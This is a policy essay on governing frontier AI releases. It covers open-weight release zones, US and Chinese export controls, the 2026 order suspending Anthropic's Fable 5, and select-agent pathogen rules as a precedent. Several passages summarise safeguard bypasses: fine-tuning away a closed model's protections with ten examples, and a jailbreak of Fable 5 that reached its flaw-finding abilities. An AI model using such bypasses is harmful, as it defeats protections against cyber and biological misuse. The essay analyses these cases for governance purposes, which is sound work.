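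These examples are good evidence that people work around restrictions, but weak evidence that more people come to harm as a result. An employee who pastes a report into a banned chatbot creates a privacy problem, but has little in common with somebody seeking a pathogen. A restriction that many people evade can still keep a capability from those who lack the money or contacts to get around it.

Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models. Researchers did this to an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer submits, test the altered model and shut it down, none of which it can do for a copy on the customer's computer.

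The proposed alternative is to publish weights but govern the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body to oversee them. If this worked, it would restore some of the control lost when weights are published. It would first have to address the many existing chips that lack such features and the threat to civil liberties from hardware that can be used to monitor its owner.

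### Deciding when to publish

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 as a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a company that publishes frontier models. They recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model, because the developer cannot add protection later. Their four considerations are where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

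The result is one of three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, provided that even versions without safeguards would pose an acceptable risk. It should stage or restrict the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. The framework leaves the choice of zone to overall judgment, without numerical cutoffs specific to open models. A company that wants to publish could therefore persuade itself that its model is green, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in where the lines fall. Still, Z.AI is in the business of publishing weights and has endorsed a rule against publishing some of them.

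Z.AI used a staged approach for its GLM-5.3 model in August. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through the company's own service followed, and the weights came out last. Staging has a cost, since everyone else has to wait, but it gives the developer a chance to discover a danger while it can still change its mind. Waiting is worthwhile when:

chance the model is dangerous × chance the trial reveals it × harm avoided > benefits lost by waiting

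Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous enough to cause $20 billion in harm, and that a trial would reveal the danger half the time. The trial would then avoid $200 million in expected harm. If each month of delay costs the public $50 million in lost benefits, the trial can reasonably last up to four months. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the trial would avoid less harm and should be shorter.

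A developer may also learn that a model belongs in the red zone only after publishing it. Tse and colleagues say that the response must then shift to the wider ecosystem. Websites can take down the copies they host but cannot remove those on private computers. Much of the remaining protection therefore has to come from defenses for the likely targets, such as software fixes and vaccines, which correspond to masks and gloves on the workplace hierarchy.

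## Export controls on models, weights and remote access

Developers mostly decide whether to publish a model's weights or sell access to it abroad. Governments can take over part of that decision with export controls, laws that require permission before certain goods, software or know-how go to another country or to a foreign person. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied such controls to two AI models already in use, and their developer switched both off worldwide the same day.

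Governments have long used export controls for goods and technology that are valuable, dangerous and easy to move, so these controls are an obvious precedent for AI. But officials designed them mainly to keep such things from rival states, and someone who misuses a model may be a citizen who never leaves the country.

### How the controls work

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Department of Commerce. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

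Every entry on the list has a code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, which covered model weights until November 2026, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. An exporter looks up an item's code to check whether the item needs a license for its destination, since the same item may need one for China but not for Canada.

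An item that can normally be exported to a country without a license may still need one because of who will use it, or for what. For example, a seller needs a license to export an ordinary computer if the seller knows that the buyer will use the computer in a foreign missile program. BIS can also write to one company to require a license for a particular export, with immediate effect and no public comment. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, and published a general rule two months later.

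An export can take place entirely inside the US. If a California company shows controlled designs to an engineer from India who is in the US on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule applies only to foreign persons, a category that excludes US citizens, permanent residents and refugees.

Export controls mostly exempt published information. A professor needs no license to put a paper online, even if foreign militaries will read it. This exemption makes sense for secrets, since a license cannot protect something everybody already knows. It works badly for hazards, because a company might need a license to send a dangerous model's weights to one laboratory in France, but not to post them publicly, where any laboratory or criminal group could download them.

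### Encryption and intrusion software

The US government has tried to control exports of software before. Until the late 1990s, it listed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The only versions companies could easily export were weakened ones, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

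Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code, the text of a program that people can read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on appeal.

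By then the controls had largely failed. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, had exported it legally by printing its source code as a book and scanning the pages abroad. Some browsers and websites still supported the weakened export-grade encryption 15 years after the rules ended, and researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could make them fall back on it. This left Americans, whom the policy was meant to protect, exposed to attack.

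Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program was, because nobody could learn a method by reading them. At 3,000 characters a page, a two-terabyte file would fill more than 600 million pages. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can check a scientific claim would have a better free-speech case.

The second precedent concerned hacking tools. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls on systems for creating and operating "intrusion software." Members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the Commerce Department proposed a US version in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also cover their own work. For example, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's program might have needed a license to send the company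 proof of the flaw.

Commerce shelved the proposal. In 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted work to report flaws and respond to attacks, and a US version took effect in 2022. Writing controls that defenders could accept took nine years because attackers and defenders use the same tools, and a list of technical features could not distinguish attack from defense. The same difficulty came up in 2026, when the US government acted on a report that involved asking a model to find and fix flaws.

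### Model weights on the control list

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened controls on AI chips and created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best American models and chips to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions.

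The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. That much computing would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips roughly three months at 40% of their top speed. Open-weight models were exempt regardless of how much computing was used to train them. The rule also gave cloud companies a new warning sign, a foreign-headquartered customer who wanted help training a model above the threshold.

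Training compute is a convenient legal threshold because it is easy to count and developers know the figure before training ends, but it is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained only on biological data could use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still be more useful to someone designing a virus than a huge general model. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. At the pace of improvement between 2012 and 2023, an equally capable successor to a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need an eighth as many two years later, and would fall outside the control.

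The rule went into the regulations in January 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

Commerce could not repeal the rule by press release, however. GAO examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request and concluded on May 12, 2026, that the rule legally remained in effect. Commerce had told GAO that it was only beginning to repeal it. GAO also found that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that this left companies to judge for themselves how much risk to take. A company could ignore the control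 on weights and expect no penalty, at least until the policy changed.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from the US government about Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. It required a license before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes its two legal grounds:

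1. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's legal complaint described in Hale (2026), *'Way out of line'*. Willful violations of the act can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company in this position has good reason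 to do more than the order requires.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The more dangerous version therefore became available again first, presumably because Anthropic knew who was using it. Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had never had to prove their identity or nationality.

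OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week under a similar limit. The government had asked it to restrict the model to vetted partners at first, according to DW, and OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials. The company called this a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable release process under a June 2 executive order.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could provide Mythos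 5 to US organizations but was to coordinate with the government before expanding access to its other partners at home and abroad.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also proposed an industry-wide system for scoring how severe a jailbreak is, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom* page. Such a system could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how severe a jailbreak was.

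### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown, relying on press coverage, says the concern was access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Washington had stepped up oversight of new models because it feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

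Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a former administration official who worried that the controls would stay if the company kept dismissing issues raised at the highest levels of government.

Anthropic described a much more limited method, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the concern.

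This argument about marginal risk is valid but limited. If another public model gives the same help, removing Fable does not stop people from getting it. But a demonstration on easy flaws cannot show what the method would have done with hard ones. Fable was much more capable than the models Anthropic compared it with, so a bypass that reached more of its abilities would have been more serious than the examples suggested. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that testers had found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of abilities.

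The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Anthropic's later decision to let ordinary users search for flaws with Fable 5.1, while still restricting exploit writing, favors its account. It suggests that the company, at least, did not come to regard searching for flaws as too dangerous for the public.

Even if the government was right about the jailbreak, a ban on foreign users was a strange remedy, because it would have left an American criminal free to use the same method. It also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models for two weeks, some of whom may have been able to help repair the safeguards. Domestic misuse of Fable stopped only because Anthropic could not carry out the order as written.

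Anthropic complied, but objected that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer, because all their safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks. It still said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Whether a model is "technology"

The letter raised legal questions that mattered well beyond Anthropic. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

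Export law applies to commodities, software and technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Jet engine blueprints qualify because a factory needs them to make the engine. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify an item that Fable or Mythos was necessary to develop, produce or use.

One could try to fill the gap by arguing that a model that writes exploits counts as technology for developing intrusion software, which is close to what the Wassenaar members had in mind. But it would be hard to show that the model is "necessary" for that development, because people wrote exploits for decades without Fable. Anthropic's point that other models could find the same flaws makes this even harder.

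The regulations include "models" in their examples of technology. But according to Mayer Brown, that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before AI models of this kind existed, so it is weak support for controlling a chatbot.

Weights would have been easier to control, since the AI Diffusion Rule named them and was still in the regulations that June. But Anthropic was not sending its weights to anyone. Customers received only the model's answers, so a control on weights would not have addressed the Amazon researchers' discovery.

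### Whether using a model is an export

The letter treated remote use of a model as a release of the model to the user. Commerce had taken nearly the opposite view of other software for 17 years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009. Under that opinion, a company could run software on an American server and let a foreign customer use it over the internet without exporting it, as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

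BIS repeated the view in 2011 and 2014, and the cloud industry relied on it. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

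The government also had a respectable argument for treating frontier models differently from other software hosted on American servers. Payroll software gives a foreign company back its own data with the calculations done, but a frontier model can return technical information that the company never had. If that information would need a license when an engineer emails it, it is odd that it needs none when it comes from a model.

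The argument supports controlling only answers that contain controlled technology. This is much narrower than the control in Commerce's letter, which covered every answer, including recipes and poems. The narrower control would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide which answers qualify, and the classifiers used for this already make many mistakes.

The letter also went further than its second ground, the rule on military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a ban on all foreign persons, regardless of their country or occupation.

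Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the US government in June in a case that could have tested the order in court (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement.

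Legion dropped the suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). As in Bernstein's case, the government eased the restriction before the courts had finally decided whether it was lawful. Commerce could still send another company the same kind of letter, and neither side could be sure of winning a lawsuit over it.

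Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the letter could require licenses for foreign employees who maintain AI systems, and for any cloud product that finds software flaws.

As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a holding category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Developers could then check a model against those features before release. The list would have to describe capabilities rather than name companies, and tests for dangerous capabilities are not yet precise enough to make that easy.

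### The November rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule five months after the letter, but it dealt with computing power. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, responds to a simple way around the chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent them in a data center in another country and train its model over the internet.

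Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that they know will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A data center that later starts serving such companies also needs a license, and one that already serves them has 90 days to get it. Systems that recommend products and videos to customers are exempt.

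The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 chip rates about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The count covers a single data center or several that operate as one, so a company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. That would be awkward for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but fine for running many copies of a finished model. Researchers used one chip for less than a day to restore the missing viral knowledge to a filtered protein model, and the rule was never meant to stop work on that scale.

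The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided some of June's legal trouble by regulating the chips according to how people will use them. A chip shipped to Malaysia is plainly an export, so BIS did not have to argue that each use of it over the internet is also an export. BIS said in its press release that it aimed to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. Wiley Rein's lawyers think the rule narrows the old position on remote use without overturning it.

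The same rule finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted entry 4E091. By December 2026, the United States had detailed controls on the chips used to train frontier models but no entry on its control list for the weights themselves. General rules about dangerous users and uses may still cover weights, but the list no longer specifies when a developer needs a license for them.

### China's draft controls

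On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

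| Measure | Sending weights abroad | Foreign use over the internet | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | License for large closed models | Not covered | Exempt |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted after 18 days) | License | License | Not relevant, since Anthropic had not published the weights |
| US rule of November 2026 | Entry for weights deleted | Covers rented chips, not answers from a model | No specific control |
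| China's draft, October 2026 | License for restricted models | Not covered | Exempt if already public; simpler licensing otherwise |

The Chinese draft does not cover the kind of use that the American letter restricted. This omission is sensible if the goal is to keep valuable technology in the country, because a foreign customer who types questions into a website does not obtain the model itself. But it leaves a large gap in protection against misuse, even though the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims.

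The provision on open-source exports could matter more. If the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models need even a simplified license for their next releases, the government will have a chance to stop a dangerous model before its weights are released. It could equally keep a commercially valuable model in China. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

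### Nationality, destination and intent

Export controls suit chips best, because chips are physical objects that a few companies make and that somebody has to ship. They suit model weights fairly well while the developer keeps the weights private, since the main worry is that a rival state will get a copy. A license requirement would stop a developer from putting its best model on a poorly guarded server in another country, and it would give prosecutors a charge to bring against an employee who sold a copy abroad, though it would not stop a thief.

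Export controls are much less suited to preventing the misuse of a working model. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, 80 million of them foreign, and 1,000 users are malicious. If the government bans all foreign users, the number of malicious users removed depends on how much likelier a foreign user is to be malicious than a domestic one.

| How likely a foreign user is to be malicious, compared with a domestic user | Malicious users blocked | Malicious users who remain | Innocent people blocked for each malicious one |
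|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 800 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Twice as likely | 889 | 111 | 90,000 |
| Ten times as likely | 976 | 24 | 82,000 |

The hypothetical detector in the earlier base-rate example flagged about 105 innocent people for each malicious one, already too many to justify banning everyone it flagged. Screening by nationality would flag hundreds of times as many innocent people for each malicious one, even assuming foreigners are ten times as dangerous.

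The strongest argument for such a ban is in the last row of the table, where it removes almost 98% of malicious users. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, a government might think the ban worth the burden on 80 million people, at least for a few weeks while the developer repaired a serious flaw.

But the calculation assumes that people cannot lie about their nationality. Several of the Chinese, Russian and North Korean groups whose operations Anthropic has described were already lying about who they were, so a ban on foreign users would mostly stop people who answer the nationality question honestly. Foreigners who were shut out could also turn to a Chinese open-weight model.

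End-use rules come closer to what a developer needs, because they depend on what the customer will do. They require an exporter to act on what it knows or ought to find out. This works well enough for chips, where an exporter can investigate a few hundred buyers and each sale is worth millions of dollars. A developer cannot investigate a hundred million customers in the same way, and an end-use rule would not make their purposes easier to see.

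Even a perfect end-use rule would leave out domestic users, because export law does not apply when an American asks an American company's model for help with a crime in Ohio. A trusted access program can judge foreign and domestic users by the same standard. It might approve a penetration tester at a Canadian hospital whose employer vouches for her, and refuse an anonymous applicant from Chicago. The letter of June 12 would have cut off the Canadian tester's access but not the Chicago applicant's.

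## Select-agent rules for dangerous pathogens as a precedent

Export controls depend mostly on where something is going and who will receive it, but the US rules for dangerous pathogens also cover simply possessing them. A scientist in Ohio may not keep Ebola virus in a freezer without federal permission, even if she is an American citizen and plans never to ship it.

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists because they could severely threaten health or agriculture. Rules under a 1996 law mainly regulated shipments between laboratories. Congress extended the rules to possession after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the Federal Select Agent Program began in 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together.

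### From the list to the inspection

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) contains the main rules for agents that threaten people. Its *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) covers threats to plants, and a third set of rules, which CustomsMobile (2005) reproduces, covers threats to animals.

The university first has to register. The health department's own list has 36 entries, including Ebola virus, ricin and smallpox, and eight more agents threaten both people and animals. A registration certificate covers one location and specific agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The university must also name a responsible official who has the authority to enforce the rules and is physically present at the site.

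The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment of each person who will have access. "Access" includes the ability to get hold of an agent, so a technician who could open the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. A cleaner without approval needs an approved escort wherever he might gain access to an agent.

The laboratory must keep an inventory of the agents in long-term storage, with a record of who removed each one and when it came back. The government must approve each transfer before the laboratory sends an agent to another laboratory, and the recipient must normally be registered for that agent. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and alert the government immediately if the package is more than 48 hours late.

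The laboratory must report a theft or loss at once, even if it has already recovered the material. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records. A registered laboratory still needs separate approval for certain experiments, including some that could make an agent resistant to drugs.

The Federal Select Agent Program is small. It reported 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024, or about 39 people per organization. It conducted 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers that year.

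### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Registered laboratories need both a security plan to protect the agent against unauthorized access, theft, loss and release, and a biosafety plan to protect workers, the public and the environment from the agent. A torn glove may require a biosafety response even without a security breach.

The regulations include the usual definition of information security, which covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. But they apply it to information and computer systems, such as those that control doors and hold inventory records. They have separate rules for the pathogen, because a laboratory could keep all its data secret, accurate and available while a virus escaped through a faulty air filter.

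Biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4, set the protective measures a laboratory needs for its work. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on them. In both systems, protection should increase with danger. But biosafety levels concern containment, and a scientist who follows every containment procedure could still steal a sample. Anthropic's level 3 protections cover both the theft of weights and the misuse of a deployed model, so they resemble the two plans combined more than a biosafety level.

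Containment is also a simpler goal for a laboratory than for an AI company. Ideally, no live virus ever leaves the laboratory, but a chatbot is useful only if it answers people, so the company has to decide which answers to allow.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

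Part of the evidence was genetic. Some of the bacteria in the letters had unusual mutations, and investigators looked for the same mutations in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. The matches pointed to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a National Academies committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but wrote that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The committee did not review the rest of the evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

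If the FBI was right, the attacker had a key, the proper training and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. Even if it named the wrong man, an insider at some laboratory is a likely explanation, because fairly few laboratories held the strain found in the letters.

The new checks on individuals might not have stopped such a person. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the FBI's assessment as an electronic records check, which can reveal a conviction but not a secret plan. In 2024 the program barred 18 people because of these assessments, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the FBI began these checks, so he presumably passed one.

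### Personnel reliability

The military has long used personnel reliability programs to assess, initially and then continually, whether people are fit to handle nuclear weapons. In 2010, President Obama signed an order that moved the select-agent rules toward this approach. The order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, calls for security that fits each agent's risk and limits harm to legitimate research.

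Rules revised in 2012 put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them must assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to monitor it afterward. Staff must report any problem, their own or a colleague's, that could make access unsafe. Everyone gets a yearly briefing on insider threats. The laboratory needs at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be able to hold an intruder until they do. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox needs a Top Secret clearance.

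The rules therefore treat an approved scientist as a possible source of harm, while ordinary access control mostly does not treat users this way after they log in. It is unclear whether the monitoring works. In 2009, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national personnel reliability program, partly because it found little evidence that such programs work and feared they would drive scientists out of the field. Requiring researchers to report their own problems may also discourage those with depression from seeking treatment.

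False alarms are tolerable in a program this small. If the suitability reviews wrongly flagged 1% of the 8,902 approved people, that would be 89, or fewer than one for every two organizations. Someone who knows the flagged person could talk to them in each case.

### What lists and inventories miss

A list of named organisms gives laboratories clear instructions, but it changes slowly. The virus that causes SARS spread around the world in 2003, but laboratories that held it had until December 2012 to notify the CDC. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although certain laboratory-made hybrids of it and the SARS virus are.

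To try to keep up with synthetic biology, officials have written the rules to cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, as well as modified versions of listed agents. But a new organism with no listed relative would fall outside the rules until somebody recognized the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the U.S. biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

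Inventories can also fail to reveal theft. Laboratories must record the current quantity of each toxin, but for living agents they mostly count containers, because bacteria and viruses can multiply. Someone could therefore take a trace from a vial without changing the count. In this respect, pathogens resemble model weights more closely than explosives or chemicals do.

An inventory also cannot include material that everyone has forgotten. In 2014, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. A year later it emerged that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending other laboratories, nearly 200 in all, live anthrax that it believed was dead. The transfer approval rule did not prevent this, because nobody thought the packages needed approval. Since 2017, the rules have required laboratories to confirm by testing that their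 methods for killing an agent work.

Reports to the program also vary widely in seriousness. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, none of which made anyone ill or spread beyond a laboratory, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. They reported no thefts and nine losses, eight of which were record-keeping errors. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review from 2015, found that the reporting form did not show how risky an incident was. The review also recommended studying which inspection findings were associated with danger. An AI regulator that collected thousands of reports about jailbreaks would have the same problem telling serious reports from minor ones.

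GAO found in 2017 that the program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, since the CDC and the Agriculture Department, which run it, both have laboratories of their own.

The select-agent list also does not cover the machines people use to grow and study the organisms on it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, examined how federal agencies dispose of unneeded laboratory equipment. From fiscal year 2022 through 2025, agencies sold export-controlled equipment to apparent resellers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*.

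### The burden on research

Every approval takes time, and some scientists will choose to study something else. A country may need their expertise in an outbreak, so losing them may also make it less safe.

A July 2026 policy raises the same problem by restricting kinds of work instead of listed agents. It ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or help it spread. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the categories were broad and that stopping the research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer wanted more investment in safe facilities and training instead.

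Rules that define danger by the type of work also cover organisms that aren't on a list. But researchers then have to predict what an experiment will produce, and defining which work is covered is much harder than listing organisms. AI developers make a similar tradeoff when they set thresholds by capability instead of naming particular models.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA from a company that makes it chemically from a sequence they send. Under gene-synthesis screening, the company checks who the customer is and compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. It can do this without knowing whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, an AI company's chatbot or a stolen model.

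US screening of nucleic acid synthesis began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the government revised this guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of research funding. The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within months, but the new policy did not appear until November 5, 2026.

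NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen all but the shortest orders with software that NIST has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must not run a job unless an approved screener has authorized it, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

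The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen all customers anyway, but one with only private customers can save money by not screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, called for mandatory screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market, and NTI wants a combined version to become law early in the Congress that begins in January.

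*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story, reports that several biosecurity experts welcome the new US policy on synthetic DNA, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

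*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US rules could still affect foreign suppliers, because companies abroad that want American customers may adopt them. Screening is useful against AI misuse mainly because it works even after a dangerous model's weights have become public. But it protects only against attacks that need a supplier, and someone who wants to break into a computer network doesn't need to order anything comparable.

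### Applying the rules to a model

Most of the program's elements have a plausible counterpart for a frontier model, at least while the developer keeps the weights private.

| Select-agent rule | Counterpart for a model | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| List of agents | Models that reach a capability threshold | Partly, since the tests are imprecise and further training can change a model |
| Registered laboratory | Licensed developer and data center | Yes, for private weights |
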